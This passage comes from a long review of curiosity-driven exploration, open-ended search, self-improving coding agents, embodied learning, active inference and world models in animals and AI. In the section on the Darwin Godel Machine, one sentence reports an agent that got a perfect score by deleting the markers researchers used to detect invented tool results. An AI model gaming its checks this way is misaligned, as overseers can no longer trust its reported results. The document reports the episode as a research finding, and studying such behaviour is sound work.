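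Bhaskara and Wang tested this on a grid of 900 cells, where half the cells showed fixed pictures and the other half showed static. After 35,000 steps, they measured how badly each agent still predicted the fixed pictures.

| Reward | Remaining error |
|---|---|
| Prediction error | 7.11 |
| Visiting less-visited cells | 5.59 |
| Learning progress after one update | 2.94 |
| None, with random moves | 2.35 |
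| Current error minus estimated final error | 1.86 |

The agent rewarded for prediction error learned essentially nothing about the pictures. The agent rewarded for simple learning progress did worse than one that moved at random, because it measured its progress on the same observation it had just trained on. Training on one burst of static slightly lowers the error for that burst, which looks like progress even though the next burst will be unrelated.

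Bhaskara and Wang's own reward is the most successful. They train a second network, called a critic, to estimate the error that will remain when the agent has learned all it can, and subtract this estimate from the current error. For static, the reward soon falls to about 7.07 − 7.07 = 0. The critic can learn this quickly because it only has to estimate how hard something is to predict. Their grid is a toy environment, and random movement does unusually well in it because there are no obstacles. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, also improved exploration with a similar correction in a three-dimensional maze and in Atari games.

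Static is the simplest trap, but a perfectly predictable world can also trap an agent whose model is too weak to learn it or whose sensors miss something important. Learning progress deals with this too, because it depends on what that particular agent can learn.

### How children explore

In *Exploration in 4‐year‐old children is guided by learning progress and novelty*, Poli, Meyer and colleagues (2024) tested which of these rewards best describes how young children explore. The children played hide-and-seek on a touchscreen with three characters and guessed where each would appear from behind a hedge. They could switch characters whenever they liked, and correct guesses earned no prize. The characters differed in how randomly they hid and how often they changed their habits.

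The team used the guesses of 87 children to estimate each child's error, progress and familiarity with each character. When children switched, they tended to choose a character that was newer to them or promised more progress. Expected error had no detectable effect. Learning progress therefore fits the children's choices better than prediction error does, but the evidence is weak because the effect of expected progress only just reached statistical significance and the children as a group did not get significantly better at guessing.

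Adults don't always avoid tasks that are impossible to learn. *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration* (Ten, Kaushik et al., 2021) reports an experiment in which 382 people guessed which foods four families of cartoon monsters liked. One family's preferences were random. Statistical models that included learning progress fitted people's choices best. Yet participants told to learn as much as possible for a test spent 37% of their time on the random family, compared with 23% for those who were free to do as they liked. Equal attention would have been 25%. Participants had no way to know that the task was impossible, and learning anything hard requires continuing through some periods without progress.

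*What's in the Box?* adds that preschoolers consider what they might find and whether they could use the information later, so they are more selective than any single formula suggests. *Childhood as a solution to explore–exploit tensions* argues that childhood itself is a period for exploration, and that its flexibility conflicts with the focus and planning skilled adults need. A language model also trains for a long time before it has to be useful, but it doesn't choose its training data.

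### Agents that make their own problems

Pierre-Yves Oudeyer, a co-author of the monster experiment, has built robots driven by learning progress since the 2000s. In an experiment published in 2007, he and his colleagues put a robot dog on a baby's play mat with objects to bite or hit and another robot that responded to sounds. The dog favoured actions whose results it was getting better at predicting. It began with simple movements and moved on to the objects and the other robot, in an order that nobody had programmed.

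Cédric Colas, Oudeyer and others extended the idea to goals. They call an agent that sets its own goals autotelic. In their 2019 system CURIOUS, a simulated robot arm chose among several kinds of goal, such as reaching a point or stacking cubes. It mostly practised those where its success rate was changing fastest. Suppose its success rate has risen from 20% to 35% at pushing a cube and from 95% to 96% at reaching, but has stayed at 0% at moving a cube it can't reach. Apart from a small share of random choices, it will spend about 94% of its practice on pushing, which accounts for 15 of the 16 percentage points of change.

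CURIOUS responds to how much its success rate changes, whether the change is up or down. If success at stacking fell from 80% to 50%, ordinary learning progress would be negative, and the agent would avoid stacking just when it needed practice. Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024), in *Why learning progress needs absolute values*, recommend the same correction for models of human curiosity. The arm could choose when to practise each kind of goal, but only from the kinds its designers had written.

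POET (Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer), which Rui Wang, Lehman, Jeff Clune and Stanley introduced in 2019, also generates the environments in which agents learn. It keeps a set of pairs, each consisting of an obstacle course and a two-legged simulated walker, and repeats four steps:

1. It alters existing courses, for example by widening a gap or raising a stump.
2. It keeps new courses that are neither too easy nor too hard for the current walkers, and favours those least like earlier courses.
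3. It trains each walker on its own course.
4. It tries walkers on one another's courses and replaces a course's walker when another does better.

POET's walkers crossed courses that walkers trained from scratch with the same method could not. Training on gradually harder versions of the hardest courses also failed. POET's transfers of walkers between courses help explain its success. One walker on flat ground had settled into shuffling on one knee. Its descendant had to stand up to cross a course with stumps, which someone training only for flat ground would have had no reason to add. When POET moved the descendant back to flat ground, it beat the original.

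In *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds*, Jiang (2023) chooses training levels by regret, the difference between the best possible score on a level and the agent's own score. Regret is zero both on levels the agent has mastered and on impossible levels, where no agent could do better. Jiang's system turned simple starting levels into complex mazes and rough terrain by repeatedly editing levels with high regret. The system has to estimate regret because it doesn't usually know the best possible score.

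### When is a system open-ended?

POET could vary only a few features of its courses, so it would eventually have run out of new kinds of problem. In a 2024 position paper, Edward Hughes and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a test for systems that keep producing new things. They call a system open-ended if an observer finds what it produces both novel and learnable.

Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's expected error in predicting what the system will produce at time T, after watching it until time t. The output is novel if, for any fixed t, there is always a later T with a higher error. It is learnable if, for any fixed T, the error falls as t increases. For example, a physicist who stopped reading in 1900 would probably be more baffled by the physics of 1930 than by that of 1910, but would understand the 1930 physics better after reading everything up to 1920. A clock fails the first condition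 because it never becomes harder to predict, and static fails the second because watching more of it doesn't help.

Hughes and colleagues argue that a generative model trained on a fixed body of data is not open-ended by this definition, because an observer with enough time could learn everything it tends to produce. The definition concerns endless output, so no finite experiment can confirm that a system meets it. It also doesn't require the output to be valuable, so a machine that drew ever more intricate wallpaper could qualify if its patterns stayed learnable.

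### Agents that rewrite their own code

A self-improving program might be one way to keep producing new things. In 2003, Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a program that would rewrite itself whenever it could prove that the change would help. Such proofs are almost never available for real programs, so the system in *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) tests its changes instead.

The system starts with one coding agent. In each round, it selects a parent from an archive of agents, favoring those that score well or have few offspring. The parent examines its failures on programming tests and edits its own harness to create a new agent. The system then tests the new agent and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores below its parent. Like AlphaEvolve, the system leaves the language model's parameters unchanged.

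The best agent's score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a test that uses real bug reports, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. Among other things, the agents had given themselves better tools for editing files and learned to compare several solutions. The system did worse without the archive or without self-modification. In a separate experiment, the researchers asked the system to stop agents from inventing the results of tools they hadn't used. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the researchers used to detect invented results.

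The archive is open-ended in that low-scoring agents can still have useful descendants. But the goal is fixed, because people chose the tests. People also wrote the procedure that selects parents and maintains the archive, and the agents could not change it.

Later systems relax some of these limits. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent partly by its descendants. If agent A scores 40% and its descendants average 35%, while agent B scores 30% and its descendants average 45%, B is the better parent. Lehman and Stanley made the same point about the maze. The survey also covers Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its tools while working on a bug. In *Group-Evolving Agents* (2026), agents share experience instead of learning only from their own ancestors.

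*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes Hyperagents, another 2026 system, as going furthest, because its agents can also edit the procedure by which they modify themselves. It calls such systems "fully open-ended" and reports that they improved in several domains. The label "fully open-ended" is stronger than the evidence supports, at least by Hughes and colleagues' definition, because a system that can edit every part of itself may still run out of improvements.

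### Language models as explorers

*Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (Pan, Xie and Wilson, 2025) tested language models with the game Little Alchemy 2. Players start with water, fire, earth and air and combine elements in pairs to make new ones. For example, two villages make a city. The game has 720 elements and 259,560 possible pairs, but only 3,452 pairs produce anything, so a player who tries pairs at random will soon be stuck.

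| Player | Average elements found in up to 500 tries |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 25 |
| GPT-4o | 35 |
| People | 42 |
| o1 | 177 |

The comparison is unfair to people, because about 90% of the 29,493 human players stopped before 500 tries, while the models used all their tries. Even so, o1, the only reasoning model in the table, did far better than the others. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model not in the table, did about as well as people.

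Pan and colleagues then compared two reasons for choosing an element: uncertainty, which is high for elements a player has seldom used, and a looser form of empowerment, the number of new elements that a choice is likely to make possible. "Human" leads to 83 new elements, for example, and "alien" to only one. People used both reasons. The older models relied almost entirely on uncertainty, while o1 gave empowerment even more weight than people did.

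The older models did hold some information about empowerment. In Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers, the team found the clearest signs of the model's choice in layer 1, of uncertainty in layer 2, and of empowerment in layer 72. Pan and colleagues conclude that the model decides before it has worked out which element would be most useful. That would explain why writing out its reasoning helps, since the late result can then influence the next word. But the layers are weak evidence for this order, because a signal in layer 1 can correlate with the choice without causing it. The game's recipes are also easy to find online, so some of o1's success may have come from memory.

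Current models now do far better than this. GPT-6 Astra plays ARC-AGI-3 efficiently, which would be unlikely if it were generally unable to explore, although the older agents in *DiscoverPhysics* had more trouble. However, both tests give the agent a goal, as does Little Alchemy 2, where the goal is to find as many elements as possible.

In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) told six models that they had no task and could do what they wanted. He gave them a memory and a way to message a human operator. Each model had three runs of ten cycles, and its output from one cycle became its input for the next.

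In seven of the 18 runs, the agent gave itself a project. One o3 agent studied ant colonies, invented an algorithm in which ants leave a scent that repels others, and wrote a test program that it had no way to run. In four runs, the agents experimented on themselves. One Gemini agent predicted its own next action and got it wrong. In the other seven runs, the agents wrote philosophy about their own nature. The choice depended heavily on the model. Every GPT-5 and o3 run produced projects, and every Claude Opus 4.1 run produced philosophy.

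Szeider attributes these habits to training data and the models' design, not to self-awareness. The instructions may also have encouraged them by describing the model as an agent "designed for continuous exploration" and telling it to choose what to explore. The agents did produce goals when asked, but they had almost nothing outside themselves to explore, and ten cycles are too few to show whether they would have kept finding new goals or started repeating themselves.

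### Does the route affect what a network learns?

Akarsh Kumar, Clune, Lehman and Stanley suggested in 2025 that open-ended search might also produce better networks. Each Picbreeder picture comes from a small network that calculates each pixel's colour from its position. Kumar and colleagues chose three pictures, a skull, a butterfly and an apple, and trained other networks of the same design as the originals to reproduce them by ordinary gradual adjustment.

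The two kinds of network drew nearly identical pictures but worked differently inside. Changing a single connection in the Picbreeder network could open the skull's mouth or close an eye, while similar changes in the trained network tended to distort the whole face. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's structure fractured and entangled, because the network stores one regularity, such as the skull's symmetry, in several unconnected pieces and mixes it with others. They suspect that large models have the same defect and that it makes them worse at generalising, creating and learning new things.

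Three pictures and a few tiny networks are very little evidence for a claim about large language models. The comparison also can't show that open-endedness caused the tidy structure in Picbreeder's networks. Those networks started small and grew, and people selected them over many generations, perhaps favouring those whose offspring varied in attractive ways. Either could have produced the structure. A large model also learns from a vast range of examples, which may push it towards shared structure in a way that copying one picture does not. The experiment does show that a messy network can produce a perfect output.

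### Who decides what is interesting?

Novelty search rewarded robots for wandering into empty space. Rewarding learning progress has a similar weakness, since an agent can make real progress on endless trivial tasks, such as collecting five stones, then six, then seven. People see at once that these tasks are much the same, but nobody has managed to express that judgement as a formula.

Generative models may be able to judge which tasks are interesting. In OMNI (2023), Jenny Zhang, Lehman, Stanley and Clune used learning progress to find tasks that an agent could learn, then asked a language model which of them were interestingly different from those the agent already did well. In a simulated world full of trivial variations, their agents learned more than agents guided by learning progress alone. In a successor, OMNI-EPIC, the language model also writes the code for new environments, so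 the designers no longer have to list the tasks in advance. In both systems, pretraining on human writing provides a way to judge what is interesting, which earlier open-ended search lacked. This supports the case for combining generative models with open-ended search.

One objection is that such a model has learned what people have found interesting so far, so it may discard a dull idea whose use nobody has seen yet. Lehman and Stanley designed novelty search to avoid this mistake. A possible reply is that OMNI's language model only has to recognise that collecting seven stones is much like collecting six, and that the agent's own experience can settle the rest.

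## Learning by acting with a body

A curious agent has to find out what its own actions do. Animals learn this by moving their bodies, long before any of them can talk. Large language models learn most of it from people's written descriptions, and several neuroscientists think that learning by acting should come first.

### Action first, language later

A child who has dropped a few cups knows a lot about fragile things before hearing the word "fragile", so the word attaches to something the child already understands. Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI*, argue that human language generally works this way, while AI developers usually do the reverse. These developers train a model on text first, then add images, and finally teach it to move a robot.

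What the child has and the text model may lack is a world model. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) lists many uses of that term, from video generators to learned simulators. Pezzulo and colleagues mean something quite specific, a set of hidden states (such as how firmly a hand is holding a cup) and a rule for how they change with each action:

P(next state | current state, action)

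They call such a model grounded if the agent built it through its own interactions with the world. They object that current training is mostly passive, meaning that someone else chose the data.

Acting has a clear advantage over watching because it can show whether one thing causes another. Someone watching a barometer will notice that rain follows when the needle drops, but if they push the needle down by hand, no rain comes, and they learn that the barometer doesn't cause the weather. An animal runs tests like this all day, since every movement checks a prediction. The strongest form of the embodied view holds that nothing can truly understand the world without such tests.

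However, text contains the results of a great many tests that other people ran, including that one. Language models also now act during reinforcement learning, at least on computers. Pezzulo and colleagues acknowledge this interactive stage but point out that it comes last and is typically much shorter than pretraining.

### A coordinate system in the brain

Their first detailed example is how a rat keeps track of where it is. A place cell, in a brain region called the hippocampus, typically fires when the rat is in one spot. A grid cell, in the neighbouring entorhinal cortex, fires at many spots, which form a hexagonal pattern across the floor. As the rat walks, its brain uses its speed and direction to update this map, so the map can work in the dark.

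Because the pattern repeats, one group of grid cells can't identify a location alone, but several groups with different spacings can. Suppose that, along a corridor, one group repeats every 3 metres and another every 4 (real spacings are usually smaller). A rat 7 metres along is 1 metre into the first pattern and 3 metres into the second, and no other position in the first 12 metres gives that pair. If the rat walks 2 metres further, both readings advance by 2 and wrap round, to 0 and 1. On a two-dimensional floor, the pattern wraps round in both directions, which gives it the shape of a doughnut's surface. Researchers have recovered that shape from recordings of grid cells.

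The grid pattern can appear before an animal has explored anything. The brain seems to start with a blank coordinate system and use movement to line it up with the world, whereas a language model starts from random numbers. This supports the biological camp's view that organisms learn efficiently, but part of that efficiency would come from evolution rather than experience.

The same circuit also seems to handle more than places. When rats learned to hold down a lever until a rising tone reached the right pitch, some of these cells fired at particular pitches. When people compared fictional characters by competence and popularity, scans of the entorhinal cortex showed a signal with the sixfold symmetry of a hexagonal grid. Pezzulo and colleagues suggest that abstract thought may be a kind of navigation that no longer depends on the body. The human evidence is indirect, since a brain scan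 averages over huge numbers of neurons and can't show that the reasoning depended on the grid.

### Competing actions

The second example is affordances, the actions that a situation offers to a particular animal. A branch affords climbing to a monkey but not to a cow. Paul Cisek, who co-wrote the paper, has argued since the 2000s that the brain prepares several actions at once and lets them compete, rather than first deciding what to do and then working out how.

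In primates, one stream of visual information runs along the top of the brain and specifies competing movements, such as reaching for one fruit or another. A second stream, lower down, helps identify the objects and, together with frontal areas, biases the competition towards the movement with the best predicted outcome. When one movement wins, the brain releases it and uses both real and predicted feedback to guide the hand. Cisek and John Kalaska recorded part of this process in monkeys that had two possible targets. Neurons for both reaches were active at first, then the neurons for one reach stopped firing when a cue ruled out its target.

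The competition includes actions that aren't possible yet. A monkey may walk out along a branch because that will bring a fruit within reach. Planning, on this account, is a search for actions that make other actions possible, which resembles the empowerment reward used in some curious agents. It also means that an animal needs to model only the parts of the world that affect what it can do. The worm *C. elegans*, with fewer than 400 neurons, manages with little more than a model of its own ways of crawling.

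### The kitten carousel

Richard Held and Alan Hein published the most famous evidence for active learning in 1963. They raised kittens in the dark and put them in pairs in a lit carousel for three hours a day. One kitten in each pair walked, and a linkage carried the other around in a basket, so both saw much the same things. Held and Hein then tested the kittens on a visual cliff, a glass sheet with a shallow drop visible under one side and a deep drop under the other. Only the kittens that had walked avoided the deep side.

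*A Call for Embodied AI* (Paolo, Gonzalez-Billandon and Kégl, 2024) cites this result as evidence that AI needs to interact with the world. But the result is more disputed than that paper suggests, as *Rediscovering Richard Held* (Bermejo, Hüg and Di Paolo, 2020) explains in its history of the work.

Held thought that an animal that moves itself can compare its commands to its muscles with the changes it then sees, and that it needs this comparison to learn. Similarly, he had found that adults wearing prisms that shifted their view sideways learned to compensate if they walked about, but not if someone pushed them in a wheelchair. Hein's team later repeated the kitten study, but had each kitten use one eye while it walked and the other while it was carried. Afterwards, each kitten avoided the cliff when it used the eye it had walked with, but not when it used the other, so the passive kittens'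 problem can't have been a general fear of moving.

Other laboratories had trouble replicating these results. Several found that people adapted to prisms just as well when someone else moved them, and some found adaptation without any movement. In 1988, Richard Walk and colleagues tested whether the carried kittens had just been bored. Some kittens that couldn't walk watched toy racing cars, while others drove a go-cart by lifting their heads. Both groups learned to see depth, while kittens that had the same light but less to interest them did not. Boredom might also explain the one-eye experiment, if a kitten paid less attention whenever it was carried.

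By the late 1970s, most researchers in the field had concluded that moving oneself helps but isn't essential. Bermejo and colleagues think "active" conflates several things, including starting a movement, controlling it and monitoring its effects. Walk's kittens were actively paying attention even though they weren't moving themselves. The carousel is therefore only modest evidence that AI needs a body, and better evidence that learners benefit from directing their own attention.

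In 2021, Georg Ostrovski and colleagues at DeepMind ran a software version of the carousel experiment, with a clearer result. One agent learned Atari games by playing, while a second trained on the same recorded moves. The two differed only in their random starting parameters, yet the second usually played far worse. An active agent that overestimates a move will try it and score less than it predicted, but a passive agent can't test its estimate, so the error can persist. The gap shrank considerably when the researchers gave the passive agent a modest share of experience from its own play. This suggests that acting matters even for a program with no body, though the experiment covered only one family of reinforcement-learning methods and did not test text prediction.

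### What a body does for free

A body can also do some of the work that a brain or a computer would otherwise have to do. Engineers have built two-legged machines with no motors or computers that walk down a gentle slope, because the swing of their legs carries each step into the next. In 2005, Steve Collins, Andy Ruina and colleagues described a powered robot based on the same principle that used about as much energy per unit of weight and distance as a person. They estimated that Honda's ASIMO, which closely controlled its joints at every moment, used more than ten times as much. Similarly, researchers found that even a dead trout can move upstream behind an obstacle, because its flexible body bends with the swirling water in a way that pushes it forward.

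Pezzulo and Levin say that organisms exploit physical limits, which also make learning easier. If a joint can take ten angles around each axis, a hinged knee has ten possible positions, while a joint that turns around three axes has a thousand. A robot whose legs bend only in useful ways therefore has fewer movements to try as it learns. The benefit is largest for movement, and there is no obvious equivalent for a system that proves theorems.

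### Active inference

Many of these researchers explain perception and action with active inference, a theory developed mainly by the neuroscientist Karl Friston. It treats both as ways to reduce one quantity, called variational free energy:

F = KL[q(s) ‖ p(s | o)] − ln p(o)

Here o is what the agent observes, s is the hidden state of the world, and q(s) is what the agent currently believes about that state. The first term measures how far those beliefs are from the ones the evidence supports, and it can't fall below zero. The second term is surprise, which measures how improbable the observation is under the agent's model. It has the same form as the penalty developers use to train language models.

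Suppose a mouse in a maze knows there is cheese on either the left or the right, with equal odds. It then notices a smell from the left, which has a probability of 80% if the cheese is there and 20% if it isn't. The overall probability of the smell is 50%, so the surprise is −ln 0.5, or 0.69. If the mouse still thinks the odds are equal, the first term is 0.22 and the free energy is 0.92. If it raises its estimate for the left to 80%, the first term disappears and the free energy falls to 0.69. The mouse can't reduce it further by thinking, because the smell has already happened. *Deep temporal models and active inference* explains that it can only act to make its next observations less surprising.

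To choose an action, the agent compares plans by their expected free energy, G. *Deconstructing deep active inference* (2023) gives a version that splits it into two parts:

−G = expected ln P(o) + expected information gain

The first part is goal value. P(o) describes what the agent prefers, but it is written as if it were a probability, so an agent that "expects" food seeks it. The second part is how much the agent expects to learn about the hidden state. The agent chooses the plan with the lowest G. *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors* (2026) uses a longer version that also rewards the agent for learning the rules of its world.

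Researchers usually illustrate the formula with a T-shaped maze. One arm contains cheese and the other an electric shock. Each arm is equally likely to have the cheese, and the agent can't leave an arm once it has entered. A cue at the foot of the T shows which arm has the cheese. To keep the numbers simple, let the goal value be +2 for cheese, −2 for a shock and 0 for the cue, and let the agent make two moves.

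| Plan | Goal value, move 1 | Information, move 1 | Goal value, move 2 | Total (−G) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess an arm and stay there | 0 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Check the cue, then go where it points | 0 | 0.69 | 2 | 2.69 |

The cue gives the agent one bit of information (0.69 nats) because it settles a question with two equally likely answers, so the agent checks it first. *Active Inference and Epistemic Value in Graphical Models* (2021) contrasts this with a purely goal-directed agent, which would go straight to one of the arms.

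That contrast seems too generous to active inference. Without the information column, the cue still scores higher, 2 to 0, so an ordinary planner that can look two moves ahead and respond to what it sees would check the cue too. Information gain matters more when the agent can't plan that far. *Active Inference* (2026) describes an agent that plans only one move ahead and still goes to the cue for the bit of information there. With the numbers above, such an agent would have no preference, because entering an arm also reveals where the cheese is, although too late to be useful. It would favour the cue if the shock counted for more than the cheese, say −4 against +2.

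The formula does avoid the trap of the noisy television, since static reveals nothing about any hidden state and so brings no information gain.

A harder problem is explaining where the list of hidden states comes from. A researcher wrote the list for the maze, but a mouse in a field has to work out which of countless facts are worth considering. *What active inference still can't do* (2025) argues that the theory hasn't explained how the mouse does this, although no rival theory has either.

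### Markov blankets

Friston and his colleagues also use the theory to define where an agent ends and its surroundings begin. A Markov blanket is a set of variables that separates an inside from an outside statistically:

p(inside, outside | blanket) = p(inside | blanket) × p(outside | blanket)

In a bacterium, the blanket might consist of the receptors that detect sugar (the sensory part) and the tails that propel the cell (the active part). If the equation holds, someone who knows the state of both can learn nothing more about the sugar outside by examining the chemistry inside.

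Markov blankets can be nested. A liver cell has one, the liver has a larger one that encloses all its cells, and the animal has one that encloses the liver. If every level reduces its own free energy, a body is a hierarchy of agents, each with its own beliefs and preferences. That would give a mathematical form to the nested goals that Pezzulo and Levin describe.

Markov blankets are too easy to find. A pendulum can also satisfy the equation, and it returns to rest when someone disturbs it, but nobody thinks it is trying to. A definition that covers both the pendulum and the bacterium can't explain what makes the bacterium an agent. Jelle Bruineberg and colleagues made a related criticism in 2022. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the Markov blanket in the 1980s as a tool for working with probabilistic models. Its location depends on which variables the modeller includes, so it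 needn't match a boundary in nature. Defenders can reply that the blanket is only a modelling tool, but then it can't be used to determine which systems are really agents.

*The Problem of Meaning* argues that a drive to reduce expected free energy could give an artificial agent standards of its own, so that things would matter to the agent and not only to its users. It also considers the objection that such a program might only model autonomy, and that real autonomy might need a material body.

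### Learning from video before moving

V-JEPA 2, which Meta released in June 2025, is the best test so far of LeCun's plan to learn a world model from video. A video generator has to predict every pixel, including the exact flutter of every leaf, which is impossible to predict and seldom useful. LeCun's alternative, joint-embedding prediction, works on summaries:

1. One network, the encoder, turns the visible parts of a video into lists of numbers called embeddings.
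2. A slowly updated copy of the encoder does the same for the full video, including the parts hidden from the first.
3. A second network, the predictor, tries to predict the embeddings of the hidden parts.

The encoder can leave out unpredictable details. It could also make prediction trivial by giving every video the same embedding. Keeping the second encoder as a slowly updated copy of the first, and not adjusting it directly to reduce the error, helps prevent this.

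Meta trained the model on more than a million hours of internet video, about 60 times as long as a four-year-old has been awake. The researchers then froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on 62 hours of recordings from a robot arm to predict how a given movement would change the embedding. For each task, the system receives a picture of the desired result. It predicts the embedding that each of many short sequences of movements would produce, picks the sequence whose embedding is closest to the picture's, makes the first movement, and plans again.

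The team tested it on robot arms in two laboratories that had contributed no training data. It picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80% of trials, and did the same with a box in 65%. Octo, an earlier robot model that learned by imitating people, succeeded in 15% and 10%. These are good results for 62 hours of robot data, but the tasks were short, the researchers supplied pictures of the intermediate steps, and performance depended on where they put the camera.

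V-JEPA 2 meets only half of the biological camp's demands. It learned about the physical world without starting from language, but it learned passively, from videos that people filmed and recordings of a robot that people controlled. Held would probably have expected a passive learner to do worse. V-JEPA 2's success suggests that watching can supply much of a world model and that a little experience of movement can supply the rest.

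### AXIOM

AXIOM, also from 2025, follows active inference more closely. It has a built-in assumption that a scene consists of objects with positions, speeds, colours and shapes. It describes their motion with simple rules, such as "keeps moving in a straight line" or "bounces off a wall". When none of its rules predicts an event well, it adds another, and it periodically merges redundant rules. It chooses moves that it expects to bring reward or information.

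AXIOM learned to play ten simple video games within 10,000 moves each. It matched or beat two strong reinforcement-learning systems given the same number of moves, and it used far fewer parameters. But its developers designed the games themselves, and they work for VERSES, a company that sells technology based on active inference. Friston, a co-author of the AXIOM paper, also lists the company's research lab as an affiliation in Pezzulo, Parr and Friston (2024), *Active inference as a theory of sentient behavior*.

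AXIOM's assumptions suit these games, which contain a few solid shapes that move in regular ways. Sutton warned against building in this sort of knowledge in "The Bitter Lesson", but AXIOM shows that the right assumptions can greatly reduce the experience a system needs to learn. It is unknown whether AXIOM could work in a real kitchen, full of cloth, steam and half-hidden objects.

### Robots built on language models

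Most robots that do useful things in unfamiliar places are built the way Pezzulo's group objects to. In 2023, Google DeepMind built RT-2 by teaching a model trained on web text and images to control a robot arm. The developers divided each component of a movement into 256 steps and wrote each step as a token, so the model could produce movements the same way it produced words. RT-2 succeeded 62% of the time in situations its training hadn't covered, compared with 32% for a predecessor without the web training. It could also follow instructions that relied on facts missing from its robot training data.

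In 2025, the company Physical Intelligence tested one of these models, π0.5, in homes it had never encountered. It cleaned kitchens and bedrooms, putting dishes in the sink and clothes in a basket. Only a few per cent of the examples in its first stage of training came from mobile robots doing housework. The rest came from other robots, the web and related tasks. When the developers left out the data from other robots, the model did considerably worse, and without the web data it had more trouble with unfamiliar objects. When the training data covered about 100 homes, π0.5 did nearly as well in a new home as a model that had trained in that home.

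Its successor π0.7, from April 2026, made some progress on unfamiliar tasks. It cooked a sweet potato in an air fryer, although the developers could find only two episodes involving air fryers in its training data. It made a passable attempt by itself and succeeded when a person talked it through the steps. In an early version of the test it succeeded 5% of the time, and rewording the instructions for half an hour raised that to 95%. The model evidently already had most of the movements it needed, and the instructions helped it combine them.

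These results are evidence against the claim that language has to come last. They are weaker evidence against the claim that robots need physical experience, since all these models also needed many hours of it.

Robot data seem to follow scaling laws, at least over the range researchers have tested. In 2024, Fanqi Lin and colleagues collected more than 40,000 demonstrations of tasks such as pouring water, and found that performance in new places improved roughly as a power law in the number of different places and objects in the training data. More demonstrations in the same place soon stopped helping. For two tasks, four people could collect enough data in one afternoon for a robot to succeed about 90% of the time in new surroundings. In late 2025, the company Generalist AI reported a power law for much broader training, on 270,000 hours of data on handling objects.

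These curves are less well established than the ones for text. Lin's team fitted theirs to single tasks, and Generalist AI has an interest in showing investors that more data will help. Robot data also take a lot of work to collect, and nobody can simply download more. At one hour of work per hour of data, 270,000 hours takes about 31 years of non-stop activity.

### Does a capable agent need a world model?

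Rodney Brooks, a roboticist in the embodied tradition, argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, and that a robot could behave intelligently by reacting to what it senses, without an internal model. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proved that an agent that is good at enough different long tasks must have such a model.

Their proof concerns a world with a finite number of states, whose rules never change and where every state can be reached from every other. A goal is a list of things to achieve in order, or a choice between such lists, and its depth, n, is the length of the longest list. An agent counts as competent if, for every goal up to that depth, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Then anyone who can observe the agent's choices can work out the probability P that an action leads from one state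 to another, with an error of at most:

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The method offers a robot a series of bets. Suppose a sticky door opens on 30% of pushes. An experimenter tells the robot to push it 100 times and lets it choose between two goals, either that the door opens at most k times or that it opens more than k times. The robot's first move shows which goal it chose. A competent robot will choose "more than" if k is 10 and "at most" if k is 50. As k rises, it will switch near 30, so the experimenter can estimate the door's probability without the robot stating it. With δ = 0.1, the formula limits the error to 7 percentage points for goals of depth 101 and 0.7 points for depth 10,001.

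The result doesn't hold for agents that look only one step ahead. Richens and colleagues proved that such an agent can do its job perfectly and still reveal nothing about these probabilities. So Brooks could still be right about simple robots, and perhaps simple animals.

The original proof also assumed that the agent sees everything and never acts at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions and shows that the agent needs to be competent at only a much smaller set of goals.

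The theorem does not depend on how the agent learned. Richens and colleagues tested their method on an agent that had learned only from a record of random moves in a world with 20 states and 5 actions. The agent failed completely at some goals, but they could still recover a fairly accurate world model from it. This counts against the idea that only a curious, self-directed learner can acquire a world model. A language model that became competent at many long tasks in the physical world would also have to contain one, however it was trained.

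But the theorem doesn't show that any existing system is that competent, that an agent uses the model it contains, or that the model would remain accurate if the rules changed. Richens and colleagues conclude that coping with a changed environment takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one. They also think that if a world model is unavoidable, developers have good reason to build one deliberately, as LeCun proposes.

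### Different routes to similar maps

There is some evidence that passive and active learners arrive at similar representations. In 2023, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found that they could read the approximate latitude and longitude of cities from the internal activity of a language model trained only on text. The model had something like a map of where things are, but a world model in the sense used here must also predict what will happen when someone acts.

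Grid cells offer a closer comparison with biology. In 2018, Andrea Banino and colleagues at DeepMind trained a network to keep track of its position from simulated recordings of movements it hadn't chosen, and some of its units developed hexagonal patterns like those in rats. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues later trained thousands of similar networks and found that most learned the task without developing grids. The hexagons appeared only when the researchers made particular choices about how the network should represent places. A network trained on recordings can therefore develop the same patterns as an animal that moves itself, but it doesn't have to, and in this case people who already knew about grid cells had chosen the settings.

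Pezzulo and colleagues accept that such convergence is possible, and that nobody yet knows which features of biological learning are essential and which are accidents of evolution, or whether passive training will reach a limit. They expect the biological route to matter most for robots that live closely with people, because human social understanding depends on feelings that begin in the body. They concede that neuroscience is still too imprecise for engineers to build from, while the method for training a larger robot model is well defined. They suspect that language models are ahead partly because the hardware suits text, which is compact, plentiful and easy to process in bulk, unlike a robot's experience.

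## Self-organisation: growth, repair and cooperation among simple parts

An animal's body, unlike a robot's, builds itself. It starts as one cell, which divides into many that move and specialise until they form a newt or a person, although no cell contains a representation of the finished animal. Self-organisation is order that arises this way, from parts that respond mostly to their neighbours. Pezzulo and Levin think it explains much of what organisms can do and machines can't. Their evidence comes largely from animals that coped with changes none of their ancestors had faced.

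### Four animals with unfamiliar problems

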